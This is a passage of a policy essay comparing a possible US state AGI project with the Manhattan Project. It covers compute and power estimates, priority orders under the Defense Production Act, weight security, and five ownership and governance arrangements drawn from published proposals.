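The government comes closest to its wartime role in the $33 billion gas-fired power plant planned for the same campus. Japan is financing the plant under a trade deal. For each such project, the United States sets up a company it controls, and the two governments split the cash equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest. After that, 90% goes to the United States. POWER Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* explains these terms and names SB Energy as the operator. A SoftBank spokesperson confirmed that the United States would build and own the infrastructure, according to Switchgear Magazine's *Japan funds $33 B power campus in US*. If that happens, the plant will be government-owned and contractor-operated, as K-25 was, but it will make electricity for a private data center.

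### What a national budget would buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much the US government could add to AI construction if it spent the same share of the economy as it did on the Manhattan Project. At its peak, the project cost about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. That share is now about $122 billion a year. NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo program was about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year now.

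These sums are much larger than the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost, which is a little over $40 billion for the whole war. Both figures are correct. Adjusting for inflation measures what the project's money would have bought, while a share of GDP measures how much of its output the country devoted to the project. The share of GDP is a better measure of national effort because the economy has grown so much since 1944.

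Berg and Ho considered a hypothetical state project that would spend $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside 20% for costs other than hardware, which leaves $195 billion a year for chips. At 2025 prices, a dollar bought about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, and they assumed this figure would rise by 30% a year.

| Year | Spending on hardware | Operations per second per dollar | Computing speed bought (operations per second) |
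|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $195 billion | 2.2 × 10^10 | 4.3 × 10^21 |
| 2 | $195 billion | 2.9 × 10^10 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 3 | $195 billion | 3.7 × 10^10 | 7.3 × 10^21 |
| **Total** | **$586 billion** | | **1.7 × 10^22** |

Training can tolerate less precise numbers, which chips process about twice as fast, so the total doubles. In practice, chips reach only about 40% of their peak speed, which brings the total down to 1.4 × 10^22 operations per second. A hundred-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the new run would be nearly 6,000 times as large.

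The figure of 27 million chips comes from a separate calculation. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the 1.7 × 10^22 in the table equals only about 17 million H100s. To get 27 million, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales forward, took the American share, and assumed that one project had nearly all the chips. They counted about $99 billion of hardware already in the country and another $230 billion a year to come. They wrote that using all of it for 100 days would give around 3 × 10^29 operations, but their headline result is 2 × 10^29. The assumptions behind the first calculation give just under 2 × 10^29, so the headline result is probably the better estimate.

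This second method matters more than the exact total. Companies were already on course to spend about as much on chips as an Apollo-sized program would, so they would have bought most of the hardware without a state project. The state's contribution would have been to use it all for one training run.

Since then, private spending has far exceeded the projection. The four largest builders expect capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about 2.4% of GDP, using the GDP implied by Berg and Ho's figures, or about three times the Apollo rate and six times the Manhattan rate. The total includes foreign data centers and Amazon's warehouses, but it would match the Apollo rate even if only a third of it went to American AI. The chip supply has also grown. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. If that total has grown 2.5-fold a year,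 in line with recent sales, it passed 27 million in the spring of 2026.

Government money could still matter in a downturn. The builders are spending because they expect customers to pay, and if revenue fell short, a government could keep building when they could not. The US government already makes large loans for electricity supply. The Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future* describes a $26.5 billion loan package to two southern utilities that are adding more than 16 gigawatts. But as long as private money is plentiful, a state project would have to offer something other than funding.

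### Pooling the chips

Berg and Ho estimated that combining the country's AI compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, even with no new chips. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together had 6.1 million, about 3.5 times as many. Reaching four to five times as much would mean taking chips from cloud customers and smaller companies too.

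If the largest project's compute was growing fourfold a year anyway, multiplying it by 3.5 would put the project about 11 months ahead. Berg and Ho estimate the gain at about a year. The project would get this head start only once, and afterward its compute could grow no faster than the supply of chips. To use every chip, the project would also have to shut down paid services, since about half of OpenAI's compute serves customers. And it would have to divide one computation among chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which run different software and sit in buildings hundreds of miles apart.

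Pooling might save more by ending duplication. The leading developers keep most of their results secret from one another, so they probably repeat many experiments that a single project would need to run only once. That project would still have to run them, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that trial runs take time however many chips are available. They note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than the company had expected.

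### Power for a single project

Berg and Ho concluded that their 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, roughly the capacity of the world's largest nuclear power plant. This is almost certainly too low. An H100 server draws 10,200 watts for eight chips, or 1,275 watts each. With another 10% for cooling and other overhead, 27 million chips would need 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would cut the figure to about 19 gigawatts after two years. They apparently reached 7.4 by also multiplying by 0.4, the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in training. But a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws most of its full power.

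OpenAI's data centers also suggest a higher number. They drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need nearly 30 gigawatts, or about 15 after two more years of the same improvement in efficiency.

Berg and Ho thought that 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation planned for 2027 could supply the whole project. If the project actually needs 15 to 19 gigawatts, those plants would cover about half of it, and the entire Portsmouth campus, due for completion in 2032, would not be enough either. Spreading the training run over several sites would ease the problem. Berg and Ho examined a single location because it is the hardest case.

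Government backing does not make a power plant quick to build. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We're operating in Trump time" at the March 2026 groundbreaking for a plant in Ohio, the developers still had to get permits and buy gas turbines. Analysts warned that any of many such details could cause long delays, according to Inside Climate News' *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*. The regional grid operator, PJM, had not heard of the plant before the administration announced it. PJM told POWER Magazine that it would treat the plant like any other, which means studying it for one to two years before giving final permission to connect. The White House and 13 governors have urged PJM to limit such studies to 150 days, but their statement isn't binding.

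The advantage of old enrichment sites is their strong grid connections, which were built because the barrier method used huge amounts of electricity. The existing lines at Portsmouth can deliver up to 4.86 gigawatts, according to the group that markets the site, though that is less than half of what the campus would use. Private builders have also moved quickly without federal land. xAI built its first Memphis data center in just over four months.

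### Permits and neighbors

A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, but projects still need state approvals. SB Energy needs Ohio's permission to fill streams and wetlands, and Kentucky's utility regulator has to approve the power contract at Paducah.

Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Both counties that contain parts of Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums, although these do not apply inside the city.

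Officials see federal land partly as a way around such resistance, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Federal land can help with the site itself, but power lines, pipelines and workers' housing extend beyond it. The neighbors also still have some bargaining power. Pike County (2026), where the Portsmouth campus would stand, has proposed that the project pay $1.5 billion to local schools and governments over about 15 years in return for a property tax exemption on up to 17 buildings. Heatmap News' *The Most Important Data Center Election You've Never Heard Of* (2026) reported that a similar question might decide the race for the top local office in the county around Paducah. Groves never faced voters who knew what he was building, but a state AGI project would be very hard to hide, because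 it would need several gigawatts of new power and the approval of public utility commissions.

### Priority orders and their limits

The government's main tool for getting priority from suppliers is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to fill designated orders first. The "DX" rating in the US-China commission's AGI proposal is based on this act. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and they suggest using it to put a project's orders for power equipment ahead of other customers' orders.

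A priority order could save months, because gas turbines and transformers are scarce and American factories make many of them. But other buyers would then have to wait, as they did under Groves's AAA ratings. Those buyers would often be AI companies, so the order might move a turbine from a private data center in Texas to a state one in Ohio. The country would gain only if the state project used the power better than the private one would have.

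The act would help less with chips, since most advanced processors come from Taiwan and much of the memory comes from South Korea. An American president cannot order a Taiwanese factory to fill American orders first, though the US government could press Taiwan to agree to it. Groves did not have this problem with pumps or magnets, which came from American factories. Berg and Ho add that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips just when the government most wanted the project.

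Their claim that the act would also let the government requisition power from nearby plants is doubtful, because Congress let the original law's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A project would probably need some other authority or a new law. Most of the remaining powers have expiry dates, so a program lasting several years would depend on Congress to keep renewing them.

### Security

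The government knows more than any company about vetting staff, classifying information and catching spies. Trump's order on the Genesis Mission already requires strict vetting of outside users and compliance with classification rules. A state AGI project could extend such controls to the AI companies' most valuable secrets, which are their model weights and the methods used to build the models.

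Putting data centers on guarded federal land would help keep out intruders and saboteurs, but a thief can still copy model weights over a network or through an employee with legitimate access. Pooling would leave fewer places to protect, but a single breach would do much more damage. Soviet spies got the design of the Nagasaki bomb despite Groves's secrecy.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the administration's newest AI body, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Clayton is an intelligence official, whereas Groves was a builder, which suggests that the administration is thinking more about threats and oversight than about construction.

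## Who would build a state AGI project

DuPont was able to build what the Chicago scientists could only outline, and it had no bomb business to protect. No AI company has both of these traits. The developers have the research knowledge and sell the product, while the cloud and chip companies have most of the capacity to build.

### Looking for DuPont's counterpart

For construction alone, the cloud companies come closest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft routinely build large data centers, and they could build another without inventing anything as difficult as K-25's barrier. A government that wanted a gigawatt of capacity could also ask Oracle or a specialist such as CoreWeave. Groves had far fewer choices when he needed a company to replace DuPont in 1946. But the cloud companies have a financial interest in the models that run in their data centers. All three have invested in Anthropic, and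 Google also makes models that compete with Anthropic's.

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the Chicago laboratory more than DuPont because they know how to turn compute into a model. Unlike the laboratory, they also sell their models, so the government would have little independent advice. Groves could ask an outsider, Richard Tolman, to check DuPont's tolerances. If a developer claimed to need another 100,000 chips, officials could consult university researchers, the national laboratories or evaluators such as METR, but none of them has trained a frontier model.

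An engineering contractor such as Amentum, which is negotiating the Savannah River lease, has no model of its own to favor. It could run a government data center much as Carbide ran K-25, but it couldn't direct the research. Google could do almost the whole job. It designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else and employs one of the leading research teams, but it also has one of the largest businesses to protect. Unless the government chose Google, it would probably need at least two companies to fill DuPont's role, one to build and one to do the research.

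### What the companies could ask for

The ability to develop new models and the best understanding of their strengths and weaknesses are mainly in the frontier labs. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal concludes that this makes the labs indispensable partners for states. DuPont was nearly indispensable to the Manhattan Project too, but it did not want to be in the nuclear business and accepted a fee of one dollar.

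A developer would want much more. Suppose the government spent $122 billion a year, matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy, and gave one developer the whole job for a fee of 2%, slightly above what Tennessee Eastman earned on Y-12's operating costs. The fee would be about $2.4 billion, which Anthropic takes in as revenue every 11 days at its October 2026 rate. Revenue isn't profit, but no developer would turn away its customers for a wartime fee. The developer might also ask for the indemnity that DuPont got, and the government would find it hard to estimate the cost of that promise, since a faulty model could do harm anywhere people used it.

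The government and the developer would also have to bargain over who controls the model's use. The government took possession of everything Hanford made, whereas a developer usually keeps its model on servers it controls and sells access. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, imagines a wartime company called McBombalds that owns the atomic bomb. McBombalds is willing to stage a demonstration for Japanese observers, or to supply a bomb that disarms itself near any population center, but it keeps an unrestricted arsenal. The analogy is strained, because AI models are also used for ordinary work such as writing software. But a contract for a state AGI project would still have to settle who could refuse a use or switch the model off.

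Using the same chips for government and commercial work would create a conflict of interest that the Manhattan District's auditors never faced. An experiment that the government paid for could later improve the developer's commercial model, and nobody could tell from the bill. The government could require separate data centers and staff, but that would also cut the project off from the company's other research, which is much of the reason to hire the company.

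Changing contractors would also be harder than it was at Hanford. When DuPont left, the reactors and many of the engineers stayed. A departing developer could hand over the weights of its latest model, but that model would soon be outdated, and the people who knew how to make the next one could go to a competitor.

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that AI's commercial setting makes the Manhattan Project the wrong comparison. He says the two differ in their political economy: Oppenheimer's colleagues wrestled with their consciences, while today's dangerous technologies run on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. He also distrusts historical comparisons in general, because people tend to choose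 stories that turned out tolerably.

The scale of AI investment supports him on the financial risk. Another of Tooze's newsletters, *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, cites an estimate by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centers and related AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.6% of GDP a year, nine times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. A president who ordered a halt would risk a recession, and the companies know it. But their leverage depends on investors' confidence. If the boom ended, a developer with Anthropic's $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases would need the government's help and be in the weaker bargaining position.

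### Aschenbrenner's forecast and a reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state AGI project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that there would be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location while builders put up a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. He said he was mainly describing what would happen, whether people liked it or not. Fortune (2025) reports that he now runs a $1.5 billion hedge fund built around his views on AI, so he has a financial stake in some of them.

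Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, most of his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. But the labs had not voluntarily merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. The administration has since added a task force, which falls far short of a few hundred researchers in a secure facility. Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2028, so it's too early to call him wrong.

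*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply from July 2024, accepts his predictions that spending will grow a hundredfold, that this will be enough for AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but argues that the state still doesn't have to own the industry. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private companies produce most of it and the military is a customer. A bomber's makers can buy ordinary steel and computers as long as they keep the last few steps of production secret. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the government oversees so much of their supply chain.

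The disagreement depends on how much a customer has to add to a model before it is militarily useful. If the customer must add a lot, the state can keep its own additions secret and buy the model like electricity. The reply cites software that raised GPT-4's score on a set of real programming tasks from about 2% to between 14% and 23%. That evidence is weaker now, because developers train models to do such work themselves, so customers add less of the value. A commenter on the reply objected that AI, unlike electricity, has a single hard step that a government could deny to a rival. That step is getting the chips and building the giant clusters, much as enrichment was for the bomb. Anyone who stole the weights would get around that step, so the state has a reason to guard them.

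The government can guard an industry without owning it. It could take part in at least five ways, which differ in who owns the data centers, who knows how to make the models, who pays, who bears the losses and who decides what to build.

| Arrangement | Owner of the data centers | Know-how | Capital | Losses | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing companies under contract | Mostly cloud companies | Developers | Investors and federal payments | Depends on the contract | Government sets goals, companies choose methods |
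| Government-owned, contractor-operated | Government | Developers and operators | Taxpayers | Government | Government |
| Merger or nationalization | A merged company or the government | Staff who agree to stay | Taxpayers, perhaps with investors | Mainly the government | Government or a board it appoints |
| Allied partnership | Member states and companies | Companies in several countries | Member states and companies | Depends on the agreement | Member states, probably led by the US |
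| State as customer and regulator | Mostly cloud companies | Developers | Investors | Investors, and the public if a model does harm | Companies, within the law |

### Existing companies under contract

The US-China commission proposed multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. This program could start quickly because the companies already have research teams working and chips running. Paying several companies would also keep the government from depending on a single method, just as Groves backed three ways to enrich uranium.

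A government that contracts out the work must still specify what it wants. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that private companies did much of the work on the bomb and the moon landing, but the government planned, scheduled and coordinated it and seldom bought anything off the shelf. Nobody does that for AGI, and a contract is hard to write without an agreed test for AGI. Much of the money could also go to training runs the companies had already planned, since they are investing far more than Washington has offered.

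The government could reduce that waste by paying only for things that ordinary customers don't buy, such as protection against foreign spies or spare capacity for an emergency. Operation Warp Speed, the COVID vaccine program in the article's title, is a useful precedent because in 2020 it paid several companies to start manufacturing before trials had shown which vaccines worked.

The type of contract could vary with the work. Compute has a market price, so the government could pay for it by the chip-hour, as the Atomic Energy Commission came to pay set prices for processing uranium. The cost of research is harder to predict, so developers would probably want to be paid their costs plus a fee.

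### Government data centers with private operators

A government that owned its data centers could decide what ran on them, replace a bad operator without moving any chips, and guard the sites. In the CSIS essay's account, the wartime Army played this kind of supporting role by building and securing the secret cities where the scientists worked. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the modern case for that role, arguing that security at the frontier labs is far too weak to stop a determined foreign state and that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things won't fix it.

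Keeping the equipment current would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion, so a budget of $122 billion would pay for about three a year. If servers make up around 60% of a data center's cost and last six years, replacing them would take nearly $4 billion a year for each site, about four times the site's operating cost. Hanford's reactors deteriorated too, but no commercial competitor was building better ones. If Congress skipped a year's funding, the plant would soon be out of date.

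Government ownership of a data center wouldn't make the hardware inside it trustworthy, either. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project using today's supply chains could install hidden Chinese devices in its own data centers. Moving production to the United States would take years. The report does not treat this as a reason to hold back, but it says the available precautions involve hard trade-offs.

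The government could own only some of the data centers, keeping the most dangerous models on its own sites and renting ordinary capacity for the rest of the research. This would protect a finished model better than the ideas behind it. Final training runs use a small part of research compute, so much of the experimental work would happen in the rented data centers, where a spy could learn from it.

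### Merger or nationalization

Combining the companies would give one project their chips, staff and results. The companies would no longer race one another, and a single management could apply the same safeguards everywhere. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) adds that a single project would give attackers fewer targets. That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a national project might employ more people than any one company does now, and the government could help several companies improve their security.

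Hadshar and Davidson still lean against centralizing. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, whose summary describes the overall balance as very unclear. They worry most that whoever controlled the only project could gain too much power. They also expect less innovation without competition, and they can't tell whether a larger American lead would ease the race or prompt China to speed up. They recommend working to make either outcome go well, instead of trying to make centralization more likely.

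Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Based on their own judgment rather than measurement, they rate the risk of misuse as low under a US national project and high under lightly regulated private development, because one closed project would spread dangerous abilities less widely. They rate the risks of war and a lasting authoritarian regime as higher under the national project. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both, and they prefer an international halt to either.

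Institutions might limit the danger of concentrated power. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize, proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block new training runs. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. A separate group would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

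The Manhattan Project had no comparable procedure for deciding whether to stop. It began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. A board could have raised the question of stopping, but it might not have been able to stop a president who wanted the weapon. The same doubt applies to a board for AGI.

The government might not need to buy the companies to get this far. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and make companies accept defense contracts. A state project could claim most of the country's frontier compute, making large training runs impossible anywhere else. But it is disputed whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts agreeing.

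The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to go further and take the companies without paying for them. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and treats control of it as a question of sovereignty. He objects to letting the companies shape their own rules. On his reading, a bill that Anthropic supports would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Some readers mistook his proposal for a bailout, and one pointed to the large sums France had paid to nationalize industries in the 1980s. Ackerman answered that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

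Current law is an obstacle for Ackerman. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the nation's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act no longer lets a president requisition property. Ackerman could reply that he is trying to change what Americans think is possible and that Congress can write new laws, but Congress can't waive the constitutional duty to pay.

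A government that took over the AI companies would also have to deal with their debts and staff. Even if Anthropic's owners lost everything, its suppliers would still expect to be paid. If the government canceled the contracts, some of the losses would fall on the cloud companies whose chips it needed. Seizing a model's weights also wouldn't enable the government to make the researchers do good work.

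### An allied public-private partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies conduct frontier training runs with private companies at shared sites with strict security. He argues that such a project would be more legitimate than one belonging to a technology company or a single state, and less threatening to everyone else. Countries would join to gain access to advanced chips.

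Belfield proposes that the members start with a pilot project and add money depending on how it goes. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. An international agency would inspect AI development, and a treaty would restrict the best chips to countries that accepted the rules. He thinks chips suit this kind of control even better than nuclear materials do. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters regulate has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

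He argued partly that training would soon be too expensive for almost any company. He expected the largest training run possible by 2030 to require five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The biggest technology companies are already investing on that scale, so they don't need allied governments' money. The supply chain is now a better argument for a partnership. As partners, Taiwan and South Korea might agree to put the project's chip orders first, assuming Taiwan's membership didn't itself provoke a crisis with China.

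The Manhattan Project shows why an ally might hesitate to join an AI partnership. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain sent scientists to the American project, and each country agreed not to use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off most of the cooperation, and Britain had to build its own plants. An ally that contributed chips or researchers to an AI partnership would want something more durable than such an agreement, such as data centers on its own soil or a copy of the weights, but either would make the weights harder to protect.

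Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, because most proposals on this scale are too general to examine. Drafting is the right place to start, but the time needed to build the institutions may be the bigger obstacle. Belfield wrote that the ones he had in mind could take years or decades. The pilot project would partly reduce this delay, since a few governments could begin it without waiting for the rest.

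### The state as customer and regulator

The fifth arrangement is closest to what exists now. Private companies develop the models, and the government buys what it needs and sets limits. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, supports this approach. It predicts that AGI will be useful in countless fields, and rejects the idea of a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence brings victory. On this view, the country that applies AGI best will gain most, and a secret military project would be a poor way to spread it. Segal also warns that government overreach would slow innovation and damage foreign trust in American technology.

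This arrangement leaves a few company heads with enormous discretion. Gibbons compares them with the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person makes a decision that could affect millions, though the harm from a released model comes later, through the people who misuse it. Gibbons criticizes nuclear analogies, including the talk of a new Manhattan Project, but she thinks they are useful for showing this danger. A crash program would shorten the time she thinks the government needs to prepare for the threats from advanced AI.

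Barnett and Scher doubt that light regulation can last. They expect governments to step in once AI becomes important enough to the military and the economy, and they have seen no credible account of how the current system would remain stable. Competition also gives each company a reason to cut corners before its rivals do.

However, the government could regulate AI companies much more heavily than it does today without owning them. In Belfield's description, companies would first tell the government about planned frontier training runs, and later have to show in advance that a run was acceptably safe. Data centers would report how customers used their chips, and regulators could eventually block the release of a dangerous model. Companies would also have to meet higher security standards. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, has defined five levels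 of protection for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies that refused to comply could lose access to chips.

A regulator of this kind would still depend on the companies for much of its information, even if the government bought more from them. The Genesis Mission's budget is too small to give the government much influence as a customer.

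### Keeping the choice open

A RAND strategy paper from 2026 avoids choosing among such arrangements for now. It proposes a "Freedom of Action" strategy, as Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark describes in his newsletter. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, lists five uncertainties behind it:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
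- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress their rivals' programs

The answers would favor very different policies. If one country could gain a decisive lead and the United States could keep it, a national project might make sense. If countries could agree to restrain themselves, a partnership or a halt would look better. RAND would therefore invest in measures that are useful either way, such as compute monitoring, technology for verifying agreements, regulators who understand AI, and emergency plans. Clark agrees that the government should spend much more on such measures. He compares current American policy to putting all one's money into a faster car and none into seatbelts or brakes. He works for one of the companies the rules would bind, but he is arguing for more public oversight.

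His summary doesn't address one drawback of waiting. Every year the companies sign larger contracts and more savers and lenders depend on them, so it gets harder to take a company over or tell it to stop. Emergency plans would be more useful if they covered the routine work of a takeover, including who would pay the suppliers and how to keep the staff.

The United States may be able to accept some delay. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026), written for Forethought, argues that the country's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which amounts to a lead of several years, while its lead in research is only a few months. On that view, the United States could cap the compute that labs use for research, and let them keep selling their models, without giving up much of its advantage. Private companies own most of that compute, so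 the government would need their cooperation or a new law to slow research, just as it would to start its own project.
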